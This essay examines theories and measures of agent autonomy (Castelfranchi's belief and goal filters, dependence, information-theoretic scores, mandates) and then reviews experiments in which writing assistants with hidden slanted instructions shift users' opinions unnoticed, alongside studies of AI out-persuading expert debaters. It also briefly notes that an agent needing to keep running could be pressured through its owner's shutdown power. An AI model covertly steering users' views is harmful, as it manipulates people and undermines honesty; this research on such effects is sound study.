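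Introspective competence presumably means an agent's knowledge of its own mind. If Tomas added that Ana has always wanted to learn about freight, she could compare this with what she knows of her own wishes, which she can judge better than he can. It also matters whether a claim fits the rest of her knowledge. In a comment for *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, a collection edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), Castelfranchi mentions the ability to integrate knowledge and to support beliefs with arguments and evidence. Ana remembers that the port authority always wants its reports on the first Friday of the month, which matches what Tomas wrote.

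Ana now believes that Tomas wants her help and needs it today, but she doesn't yet have the goal of helping him. She had planned to work on her own accounts, but she will need his records next week and expects him to supply them faster if she helps him now. She decides this is worth a lost afternoon, so she adopts his goal. Castelfranchi arranges the goals behind such an action in four levels. The highest is Ana's motive, to get the records next week. This gives her the goal that Tomas get what he wants, which gives her the goal that his figures balance. The lowest is her intention to go through the figures with him.

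On another Thursday, Tomas sends the same message and Ana again believes all of it. But the board has brought its meeting forward, so her accounts are due that evening. She would need the same four hours for both goals, and nothing she expects from Tomas matters as much to her as the deadline, so she tells him she can't help. His message has passed her tests for belief, but she doesn't have a sufficient reason to adopt his goal. She might also have refused at the earlier stage if she had seen a notice extending the port authority's deadline by a month, because then she wouldn't have believed that he needed her that day.

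The agent needs both filters. If it checked only its beliefs, it would treat every believable request as an order. Checking only its reasons for adopting goals would also leave it easy to control, even if it weighed them perfectly, because anyone could give it a false belief, such as that it will lose its job unless it helps. Later work on norms turned the second filter into a formal rule for generating goals.

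After a refusal, Tomas can still try to change Ana's mind. Castelfranchi describes influence as changing another agent's goals to change its behaviour, and his diagrams show goals and intentions based on beliefs. Tomas could tell Ana that the board meeting is now on Monday, which would remove the conflict. Or he could point out that the error in his figures will also appear in her accounts, which would give her a new reason to help. Ana can check either claim.

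Castelfranchi also says in the lecture that a goal's weight doesn't always depend on beliefs, and that a strong need or emotion can make a goal more important. If Tomas shouts, Ana may give in because she is upset, although she has learnt nothing that counts in favour of helping him. The lecture's model of influence, in which goals change only through beliefs, deliberately leaves out emotion. The double filter therefore describes people only in part, though it could exactly describe a software agent without emotions.

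### Reasons for adopting someone else's goal

Ana helped Tomas for her own gain. Castelfranchi points out that the two agents in such an exchange want different things, so each may be tempted to take what the other offers and give nothing back. In cooperation, the agents share a goal, so one who cheated would undermine its own goal. If Ana and Tomas had to submit a single joint report, she would gain nothing by leaving his half full of errors.

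In his 2013 article, Castelfranchi notes that his usual formula for goal adoption might also cover imitation. If Ana hears that Tomas wants to live in Rotterdam and decides that she wants to live there too, she hasn't done anything for him. He therefore suggests a better version:

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, Obtain(y, p), Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

The adopter's goal is now for the other agent to *obtain* p, which requires that p be true and that the other agent know it. If Ana corrected the figures overnight without telling Tomas, they would balance, but he wouldn't yet have obtained what he wanted.

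When Tomas asks Ana for help, he wants the figures to balance and also wants her to adopt that goal. Castelfranchi calls it adhesion when she helps partly because he wants her to. Adhesion presupposes an agreement between the two, whereas other help can be spontaneous or even unwelcome.

People who make requests often care about the other person's reasons as well. Castelfranchi imagines someone on a bus, perhaps an old man or a pregnant woman, who believes that another passenger ought to give up a seat, though no official rule requires it. The passenger might free the seat by getting off at the next stop, or he might stand up out of pity, out of fear, or in exchange for two dollars. In none of these cases does he acknowledge that the other person has a right to the seat. The person asking wants him to stand because he agrees that the request is justified. His reason has practical consequences,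 since people owe gratitude for a favour but not for something they are due. A threat or a payment could secure the seat, but it couldn't make the passenger believe that the other person has a right to it.

### Why a bribe can't buy a belief

An agent can't adopt a belief just to gain a promised reward or avoid a threatened penalty. Castelfranchi calls this the "non negotiability of beliefs", or the "Pascal law". Promises and threats can still change an agent's actions, because they change what it expects to happen. If Tomas threatens to report Ana for a late filing unless she helps him, she may decide to help, provided she believes that he can and will report her. If he threatens to report her unless she *believes* that his figures balance, she can't comply by deciding to. The threat gives her a reason to want the belief, but no evidence about the figures. It can only get her to act as if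 she believed him, for example by saying so or signing a statement.

*How to Change People's Beliefs?* (Fârte, 2016) distinguishes "doxastic coercion", or forcing beliefs on people, from persuading them by evidence. Fârte thinks that powerful people and institutions tend to use coercion as a shortcut, in matters of belief as elsewhere. This doesn't contradict Castelfranchi, who can say that such attempts often produce only professions of belief. But coercion can also change beliefs slowly, and the work of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician after whom the law is named, complicates Castelfranchi's position.

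In the *Pensées*, which appeared in 1670 after his death, Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on the existence of God. In modern terms, let q be the probability that God exists and c the finite cost of living as a believer. If God rewards belief with infinite happiness, then

expected gain from believing = q × ∞ − c = ∞

for any q above zero. Pascal imagined an unbeliever who accepts this reasoning and finds that he still can't believe. An infinite promise has failed to produce a belief, just as Castelfranchi's law predicts.

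Pascal's advice to this man was to behave as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said, until he came to believe. If the advice works, a promised reward can change a belief indirectly, by giving someone a reason to live in a way that changes what he believes. The law would then be true only in the narrow sense that a reward can't change a belief directly.

Suppose Ana's firm pays her to attend a weekly meeting where everybody praises its new accounting software. At first she attends for the money and still doubts the software, but a year later she thinks it is excellent. Her colleagues' reports may have convinced her. In that case, she assessed the evidence as she always does, but the firm selected the evidence. Or she may have just got used to hearing the praise. In that case, her belief changed without any decision of hers, which violates the condition that nobody can change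 an agent's beliefs automatically. An engineer might build an agent whose opinions never change through habit, but others could still influence that agent by selecting the evidence it receives.

A briber can also influence an agent's beliefs through the relevance test. Relevance depends on the agent's goals, so if he pays Ana to look for errors in one supplier's invoices, information she would otherwise have ignored becomes relevant to her. He can't choose her conclusion, but he affects which suppliers she forms opinions about.

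Pascal's unbeliever differs from Ana in that he wants to believe and goes to mass for that purpose, like Mele's smoker who hires a hypnotist. Ana acts for the money, and the firm planned the change in her opinion. Her actions are voluntary in both roles, as employee and as listener, but she has lost some of her autonomy from the firm in what she thinks of the software.

### Lies

A lie can pass every test an agent applies before believing something. Suppose Tomas's report isn't due until next month, but he lies to Ana about the deadline so that she will do his work and he can leave early. His message is relevant to her, comes from someone she has reason to trust, and fits the usual schedule, so she believes it and adopts his goal. Tomas now controls how she spends her afternoon without having interfered directly with her goals.

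*Bounded autonomy* (2007), a short summary of *Cognitive and Social Action* by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi (1995), explains that in their theory an agent can have false beliefs about its own interests or overlook some of them, and its immediate interests can conflict with its long-term ones. Another agent can therefore get it to adopt a goal that isn't in its interest, even though the double filter limits how others can influence it.

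Castelfranchi's comment for Duch and colleagues suggests a reply. He describes "autonomy in believing" as having one's own independent sources of information and forming justified beliefs, and so being able to resist wrong information or suggestions. If Ana can look up the port authority's calendar herself, Tomas's lie is much riskier for him. This is a good reply, but it makes cognitive autonomy depend partly on things outside the agent's architecture. Two agents could apply the same tests equally well, but if one depended on a single source, whoever controlled that source could mislead it. Independent sources also help against a speaker who tells only the truth but leaves out whatever doesn't suit him.

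The effects of a lie are also easier to undo than those of brainwashing. Ana can drop the goal of helping Tomas when she sees the calendar, but learning the truth wouldn't give Beth her old values back.

### Altruism

The condition that an agent adopts a goal only to achieve some goal of its own seems to rule out altruism. In his summary, Omicini calls the autonomous agent "a self-interested agent". Suppose Ana helps Tomas because he looks exhausted and she feels sorry for him, and she expects nothing in return. It would be strange if her kindness made her less autonomous.

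In 2011, Castelfranchi said that "self-motivated" doesn't mean "selfish". The motive at the top of his four levels can be selfish or concerned with others, and he thought altruistic adoption was rare but possible. This suggests that, under the earlier condition, a goal can be Ana's own even if it is about Tomas's welfare. The goal is hers because she has it, whoever benefits, so she can help him for a reason of her own without being selfish.

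Even if any helper can be said to want to help, the condition still excludes an agent that carries out a request merely because somebody made it, as an object does when another part of a program calls its procedure. It also excludes an agent whose goals someone else has overwritten.

The filters alone can't secure an agent's autonomy from its designer. An engineer could give an agent such a strong wish to please its user that it found every request served this wish and always agreed. Like the robot with an engineered curiosity, this agent would fail Castelfranchi's condition on where an agent's own goals come from, even though its second filter was working. A developer can also train a language model in ways that bypass both filters.

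### Dependence and power

An agent can have good filters and still do what a more powerful agent wants. Castelfranchi accepted this in 1995, when he argued that dependence and power relations should limit autonomy. Under the definition in his 2011 lecture, agent A depends on agent B for an action and a goal q if A has the goal but can't achieve it, and B can achieve it by performing that action. For example, if Ana wants a new contract and only her manager can sign it, she depends on him for this, whether or not either of them has thought about it.

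Suppose the manager hints that he will sign if she approves an invoice she considers inflated. She believes him, weighs her job against the invoice, and approves it. Her belief is well founded and she has her own reason to comply, so both filters have worked. But her manager has obtained an approval she would have refused anyone else, and she isn't autonomous from him regarding that invoice.

Castelfranchi and Falcone explain how this can happen by distinguishing an agent's internal resources from its external ones. Internal resources include its architecture, skills and knowledge. External resources depend on what it can access, competition, norms and other agents' willingness to help. The double filter is part of Ana's architecture, so improving it wouldn't get her a new contract. An offer from another firm would help her more.

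An agent can also depend on others indirectly. If the manager can't sign Ana's contract without approval from the personnel office, Ana depends on that office too. Castelfranchi points out that this doesn't hold for every chain. The manager may depend on a mechanic to repair his car, but Ana doesn't depend on the mechanic for her contract. She depends on a third party only if the manager can't do what she needs without that party.

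The lecture also distinguishes actual dependence from the dependence agents believe they have. Ana may think that only her current firm would employ her, when two others would too. Her manager then has power over her because of her false belief. Better information could free her from that power, but not if she really has no alternative.

Even then, her manager's control differs from the dean's, because it lasts only while he controls something she needs. Ana still thinks the invoice is inflated, and she can refuse the next one as soon as she finds another job.

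## Measuring how far a decision is an agent's own

Castelfranchi's conditions describe an autonomous agent, but they don't measure how much of a particular decision was the agent's own. Two proposals quantify this. One counts the agents who take part in a decision, and the other estimates how much the outcome depends on the agent's own state rather than its surroundings.

### A share in the decision

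In 1999, the computer scientists K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin linked an agent's autonomy to its influence on how a given decision is made. They started from a broad idea of independence. *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (Barber, Martin and Graser, 2002) describes autonomy as freedom from intervention, oversight or control by any other agent, human or not.

Suppose Ana's firm needs new accounting software. If Ana chooses it alone, she holds all the decision-making power and her autonomy is complete, or 1. If she and three colleagues have equal votes, her autonomy is limited in proportion to the number of people deciding, which most naturally means it is 1/4. If her manager chooses and informs her, she is "command driven" and her autonomy is 0. According to Luck and colleagues, who summarise the proposal, an agent that decides for others as well as itself also has complete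 autonomy, along with power over the others.

The number applies to one decision at a time, which suits the relational idea of autonomy, and engineers can adjust it. Some researchers want to supervise software agents closely at first and leave more to them as trust grows, as employers usually do with new employees. Luck and colleagues think the hard part is recognising when to adjust the number. Somebody could check the agent's performance, but they would have to decide how often. Or the agent could decide for itself when to ask for help.

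A voter's share of the votes can differ from their share of the influence. Suppose the new software needs three of the four votes. If Ana's colleagues each vote as if by tossing a coin, her vote decides the outcome in three cases out of eight. If they always vote together, her vote never decides the outcome, even though she still has 1/4 of the votes.

A more serious problem for measuring cognitive autonomy is that the number doesn't depend on how the voters formed their opinions. Ann and Beth each decide alone how to spend their Sundays, so both get a 1. Detecting influence like the dean's would require measuring what a choice depends on, not only who makes it.

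### Entropy and conditional information

In *Autonomy: An information theoretic perspective*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) offered what they called a tentative measure of autonomy. They treat an agent as a system whose state changes step by step in an environment that may also change. Roughly, the agent is autonomous to the extent that its present state helps predict its next one, beyond what the environment's history already predicts.

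To make this exact they use information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits because it always lands heads.

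Conditional entropy, H(X|Z), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. Conditional mutual information is the further reduction in that uncertainty when the same person also learns Y:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

For example, the weather forecast helps Tomas predict whether Ana will bring an umbrella. But if he already knows that she can see rain from her window, the forecast may not improve his prediction.

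Now let S be an agent's present state, E the input from outside and S' the agent's next state. In its one-step form, which considers only the present input, the measure is

I(S';S|E) = H(S'|E) − H(S'|S,E)

The agent's own influence, I(S';S|E), is how much the agent's state S adds to a prediction of its next state S' when the input E is already known. The outside influence, I(S';E|S), is how much the input adds when the agent's state is already known. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses both quantities to look for the boundaries of living things, and calls a system "informationally closed" if the outside influence is zero.

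### Four simple agents

Four hypothetical agents each have a one-bit state and receive a one-bit input. The state and input are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Agent | How it sets its next state | Own influence | Outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Copies the input | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Inverter | Reverses its own last state | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Coin-tosser | Tosses a fair coin | 0 bits | 0 bits |
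| Exclusive-or agent | Takes 1 if its state and the input differ, and 0 if they match | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The copier's input determines its next state, so its present state has no uncertainty left to remove, and its own influence is 0 − 0 = 0. The inverter's input gives no information about its next state, but its present state determines the next one, so its own influence is 1 − 0 = 1. For the coin-tosser, one bit of uncertainty remains even when both its state and its input are known, so its own influence is 1 − 1 = 0. The exclusive-or agent's input alone gives no information about its next state, but its present state and input together determine the next state, so its own influence is 1 − 0 = 1. The outside influences are calculated the same way, with the state and the input exchanged.

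The two measures together distinguish all four agents, but neither does so alone. The copier and the coin-tosser both have zero own influence, although the environment fully determines what the copier does and has no effect on the coin-tosser. The coin-tosser and the inverter both have zero outside influence. Freedom from outside influence isn't enough to make a choice the agent's own, since the coin-tosser has that freedom but its next state doesn't depend on anything about the agent.

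The exclusive-or agent behaves like someone whose mood decides whether she does what she is told or the opposite. Its two influences add up to 2 bits, although its next state contains only 1 bit of uncertainty, so they aren't shares of a whole, unlike Barber and Martin's quarters. An agent that always did the opposite of its input would have the same scores as the copier, because whoever chose the input would still control the agent completely. A conformity rate, which measures how often an agent gives in to others, would put the copier and this agent at opposite extremes.

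Let Ana's state be 1 if she is willing to help Tomas, let the input be 1 if he asks, and suppose she helps only if both are 1. If he doesn't ask, her willingness makes no difference to what she does. If he asks, it determines what she does. Her own influence is therefore 0 bits half the time and 1 bit the other half, which averages 0.5 bits. The outside influence is also 0.5 bits. An agent that responds to requests but can refuse them thus scores half as much as the inverter, which just switches back and forth, so a high score doesn't imply that an agent uses any judgement.

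### Influence that belongs to neither side

It is debatable whether the exclusive-or agent should be credited with a full bit of own influence. Neither its state nor its input alone gives any information about what it will do next. That information appears only when the two are taken together, which is called synergy. In an earlier working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues wrote that their measure works well if the system can't influence its environment. The 2008 version adds the condition that the environment must not interact with the system synergetically, because otherwise the result can't be credited to either one alone.

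*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by splitting the information that S and E give about S' into four parts. One part comes only from the agent's state, one only from the environment, one from either of them alone, and one, called synergy, only from both together. Own influence is the part unique to the agent's state plus the synergy, so it includes both the inverter's bit, which is all unique, and the exclusive-or agent's bit, which is all synergy.

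Ingel and colleagues speculate that the unique part may be a better measure of autonomy. The exclusive-or agent would then score 0, which is defensible. But with their main splitting method, Ana would also score 0, because Tomas's request alone reveals everything that her willingness alone reveals about whether she will help. That seems wrong, since she could have turned him down. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to calculate the parts.

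*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) proposes a related measure, G-autonomy, that is meant to be easy to apply. It measures how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future over predictions made from the past of outside variables alone. The method fits equations that predict each value in a series from earlier values. In their usual linear form, these equations would miss the exclusive-or agent's pattern.

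### Memory and stored commands

Ingel and colleagues also tested the measures on programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). One program had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols. The researchers hid the pattern at random moments, so that the program had to continue it from memory, and they treated the contents of its memory as its state. Own influence made up a small part of the total information that the program's state and environment gave about its next state when they hid the pattern no more than half the time, but most of it when they hid the pattern more often. Measured in bits, however, own influence fell because the total shrank. The choice between bits and proportions can therefore affect which of two programs looks more autonomous.

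In another test, a program collected food that appeared in the corners of a 25-square grid. The researchers defined its state as the corners it was heading for. When food seldom disappeared, the best strategy was to go after it every time. Once the program had learnt this, the part of the information unique to its state was zero. The autonomy measures also fell towards the end of training. Ingel and colleagues attribute this to the restrictions that near-optimal behaviour imposes.

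The results with the pattern agree with an earlier finding by Bertschinger (2009), one of the measure's inventors, who reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. But memory can also hold other people's orders. Suppose that on Wednesday a manager tells a program whether to approve or reject the next day's invoice. The program stores the order and carries it out on Thursday, whatever input it receives that day. On Thursday, the order is part of the program's own state, which fully determines what it does. The one-step form therefore gives the program 1 bit of own influence, as much as the inverter, although it is only obeying its manager.

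Conditioning on the environment's history, as Bertschinger and colleagues do, partly avoids this problem. If the history includes Wednesday's order, the stored copy adds nothing to it and the score falls to 0. But an order from last year would require a year of records, and a complete history may remove too much. If an agent follows a fixed rule with no randomness, its present state follows from its starting state and everything that has happened to it since. Once those are known, its present state adds no information, so its score would be 0. The one-step form can't distinguish Ann from Beth, but a complete history might reduce both scores, since Ann's upbringing also came from outside her.

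The designer's influence is even harder to detect, because entropy measures variation and an influence that never varies doesn't affect the score. In the test with the pattern, the researchers chose the rewards that led the program to imitate the pattern, but they stopped the training before each measurement, and the rewards don't appear in the calculation. Similarly, if an honest official refuses every bribe, her own influence on that decision is 0 bits, because there is no uncertainty about her answer. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* points out that such information measures depend on the tasks on which researchers observe an agent, so they are not intrinsic properties of the agent.

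### When the agent changes its surroundings

An agent's influence on its environment can also distort the figure. Suppose a clerk decides each morning whether the office will open late, writes the decision on a notice board and later acts on it. In another office, the manager decides and writes the decision on the board, and the clerk memorises it and acts on it. In both offices, the notice matches the clerk's memory, so anyone who has read the notice can predict what she will do without knowing what she remembers. Her own influence is therefore measured as 0 bits in both cases, which is wrong for the clerk who made the decision herself.

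For a system that fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend a different measure, which ignores the environment and uses only the information that the system's successive states share, I(S';S). This correctly gives 1 bit to the clerk who decides for herself, but it also gives 1 bit to the clerk who takes her decision from the manager. Which measure is right depends on who controls whom, and nobody can tell that from the observations alone. If the causal connections are known, a "causal" version of the measure can determine which applies. In the two offices, somebody could find out by asking who wrote the notice. Synergy remains a problem even then, because its effects can't be assigned to either the system or the environment alone.

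The score also depends on what is counted as part of the agent. Krakauer and colleagues show that counting more of the environment as part of the system never lowers either measure of autonomy. The copier scores 0 bits alone, but the copier and the source of its input together score at least 1 bit, because the source's present state predicts the copier's next one. A manager and a perfectly obedient employee may therefore score well together, but their joint score doesn't measure the employee's autonomy from the manager.

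Measuring social autonomy would require dividing the environment into other agents and everything else. If Y is what the manager does and W is the rest of Ana's surroundings, the manager's influence on her could be written as I(S';Y|S,W). This would separate his influence from that of non-agents such as the weather. But he could still mislead her by controlling what she reads, and the measure would count some of that influence as part of W unless someone traced it back to him.

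### Generating goals from motivations

Luck and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to generate goals from motivations, so on their view no measure of independence captures it. An autonomous agent can decide to give up control. For example, if Ana knows little about tax law, she may let an adviser make all the decisions about her return. Her share in those decisions drops to 0, but she chose the arrangement because it served her interests.

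The SMART framework (Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types) classifies things by their attributes, possible actions, goals and motivations. Something with attributes and possible actions is an object. An object with at least one goal is an agent, and an agent with at least one motivation is autonomous.

"Agent" has an unusually wide meaning here, because a thing can have a goal just by being useful to someone. A cup on a desk is only an object until someone pours tea into it, when it becomes that person's agent for storing tea. If a colleague then empties it and uses it to hold down papers, it becomes the colleague's agent instead. A robot that rivets panels onto an aeroplane is also an agent, but it would be autonomous only if it had motivations such as hunger or achievement.

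Each motivation has a kind, a strength and a marker for whether that strength is fixed or can vary. Hunger grows while an agent goes without food and decreases when it eats. The agent may act on a motivation once it passes a threshold, or it may act on the strongest one. It then searches a store of known goals for those that would best satisfy its motivations, leaving out any that it already has or that conflict with its existing goals. It may also drop a goal if that would help more. For a robot, hunger might be a low battery, which would lead it to select the goal of reaching a charger.

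Requests work through the same mechanism. As with Castelfranchi's agent, others must give an autonomous agent its own reason to adopt their goals, whereas they can use a cup without giving it a reason. Luck and colleagues admit that an autonomous agent can still serve a goal it hasn't adopted, as when someone knocks a colleague unconscious and uses him as a hat stand.

This account explains something the information measures leave out, which is whether an agent acts for reasons of its own. The inverter has a high own influence but no motivations, so it does nothing for a reason of its own. However, the account has no scale for how much other agents influence the goals an autonomous agent generates. Luck and colleagues deliberately set aside the possibility that generating goals comes in degrees. If a supplier of electricity keeps a robot's battery low and offers to charge it in return for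 work, the robot adopts the supplier's goals to meet its own need for power, so by this account it is as autonomous as before.

The origin of an agent's motivations also makes no difference to whether it counts as autonomous under SMART, as with the robot whose engineer chose its curiosity. Luck and colleagues say that autonomy in their sense can't, by definition, be controlled from outside, but they suggest that future users might control agents by something like drugs or hypnosis. If someone altered an agent's motivations this way, it would still have motivations, so it would still count as autonomous.

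The two approaches could be combined by measuring how much knowing an agent's motivations improves predictions of its next goals, beyond what can be predicted from what others have asked of it. This would measure how far the agent's goals are its own in the sense of Luck and colleagues, but not how far its motivations are its own.

### Autonomy as the absence of a mandate

Under a more recent definition, in Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, regardless of influence or motivation. A mandate is a revocable authorisation from a person or organisation, the principal, that sets out what the agent may do on the principal's behalf. An agent under a mandate is "delegated". To count as an agent at all, a system needs perception, intentions, constraints, feedback and some way of weighing what matters.

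An agent is no less autonomous in this sense if its goals come from outside. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that plays a game against itself, while a program that writes code for a developer is delegated. Ana took her job for her own reasons, but she is delegated when she approves invoices because the firm can withdraw her authority to approve them. Luck and colleagues would call her autonomous. The game-playing program would fail their test unless it had motivations, and it would fail Castelfranchi's condition if its goals derived from its designer's will.

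Ferreira's definition can often be checked without examining the agent's mind, which is an advantage. A contract or a set of permissions may show who can withdraw an agent's authority and who must answer for what it does. But someone can have power over an agent without being the one who authorizes it. Ferreira distinguishes the principal, who holds the mandate, from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. For example, a company may run an agent for a customer who is its principal. An autonomous agent has no principal but still has an owner. Ferreira wants every agent's owner to be identifiable and actually able to shut it down, so that someone remains accountable. If the agent needs to keep running to reach its goals, the owner's power could give it a reason to do whatever the owner wants, much as Ana's need for a contract gives her manager power over her.

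Under Ferreira's definition, an agent's status can also change without any change inside the agent. If the customer revokes the mandate but the company leaves the agent running with its goals intact, the agent becomes autonomous, provided no one else holds a mandate over it. It still forms its beliefs and goals exactly as it did before.

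## Writing assistants that shift their users' opinions

Someone who writes with an autocomplete tool decides alone which words to keep, so by Barber and Martin's measure she has complete autonomy over the text. Experiments since 2023 have found that her opinion can still shift towards the side the suggestions support, usually without her noticing.

### The first experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. They could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.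 For 508 of them, the software gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good. For the other 491, the instruction was to explain why it is bad.

Independent judges then labelled every sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. This is weak evidence of what they believed, since paid participants may accept any sentence that helps them finish the task. The researchers therefore asked everyone in a later survey whether social media is good for society. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary) for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.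 These effects are small, and most people would probably have given the same answer with either assistant.

Few users noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant's side said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Most people in both groups didn't think the assistant had changed their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the task, because they feared that people would then feel committed to them. They asked afterwards what participants had thought before the task, and those answers also leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. If the assistant caused this too, it changed what some people remembered believing, so they couldn't have discovered the shift by consulting their memory.

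### A larger study, with warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, led a follow-up with Jakesch and others, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

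In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. A third had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments for testing before writing. On a five-point scale, the people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than those who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, and their opinions shifted as well.

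Unlike the 2023 study, the second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about one of four topics. According to the press release *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), the assistant's suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. People who used the assistant shifted towards its side, while the control group's opinions did not change.

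Telling some participants about the bias, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. A general warning may fail because it doesn't identify which sentences to distrust, and every sentence may be true. Many users may also have seen nothing to guard against. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

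### Why writing with a slanted assistant changes minds

The simplest explanation is that people may let the assistant's view stand because approving a sentence is easier than thinking one up. In the 2023 study, the essays of people who finished quickly showed more of the assistant's slant, but the essays of those who took four to six minutes showed it too. Saved effort also doesn't easily explain why people would answer a survey differently after finishing the essay, or why those who accepted no suggestions also shifted.

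*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Users took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group, partly because they spent so long reading suggestions.

A second explanation is that the suggestions contained arguments people hadn't considered. The group that read the list saw arguments for the same side without using the assistant, and its opinions shifted less. This is evidence that the arguments alone don't account for the whole effect. However, that group saw the list once, before writing, while the assistant's suggestions continued people's own sentences as they wrote. People may have paid more attention to the suggestions for that reason.

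The third explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. Williams-Ceci mentions several versions of this. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written because the mismatch bothers them (cognitive dissonance), or infer what they think from what they write (self-perception). Or the assistant's side may come to mind more easily after they have spent several minutes on it (biased scanning). She told Dolan that her experiments weren't designed to decide between them.

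A writer can reject a suggested sentence and still take up its topic, so the people who accepted no suggestions don't necessarily count against self-persuasion, even though they wrote every word themselves. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 other people while replaying their writing sessions to them. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Another wrote a rebuttal to a suggestion, which meant the suggestion still determined the subject. In the 2023 sessions, users of the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and users of the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

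A further experiment could better test whether writing itself changes people's opinions. One person would write while a second only watched the text and suggestions appear on another screen. If the spectator's opinion shifted as far as the writer's, self-persuasion through writing would not be needed to explain the shift. If it shifted no further than the opinions of people who read a list, writing would probably be the cause.

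### Persuasion in the open

Users of a writing assistant think they are getting help with their own text, whereas people in a debate know that the other side wants to change their minds. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on both studies, described the users' view in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) as "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid."

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models change people's opinions by arguing openly. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or a language model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. Participants didn't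 know whether their partner was human, but the partner's aim wasn't hidden from them.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some had a lot of practice. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research on them. Most later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

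| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over human debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally it wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version, and across the groups the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the opinion shift.

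In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to tell from zero. Participants in the fourth experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The co-writing studies measured only short-term effects. People use writing assistants far more often than they debate strangers,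 so repeated use might renew a shift that would otherwise fade, but neither study tested this.

Immediately afterwards, autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 seem to have shifted people's opinions about as far as a quarter of an hour of argument with a much newer model. The covert shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale was about 12% of the distance from one end to the other, and the open shift of 12.9 points was about 13% of Hackenburg's scale. The comparison is rough because the topics, models and survey questions differed.

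### Whose opinion is it afterwards?

Suppose Ana is undecided about a proposed tax on cruise ships and writes a post about it. Someone has set up her writing assistant to suggest points against the tax. All of its suggestions are true, and by the time she finishes the post, she opposes the tax.

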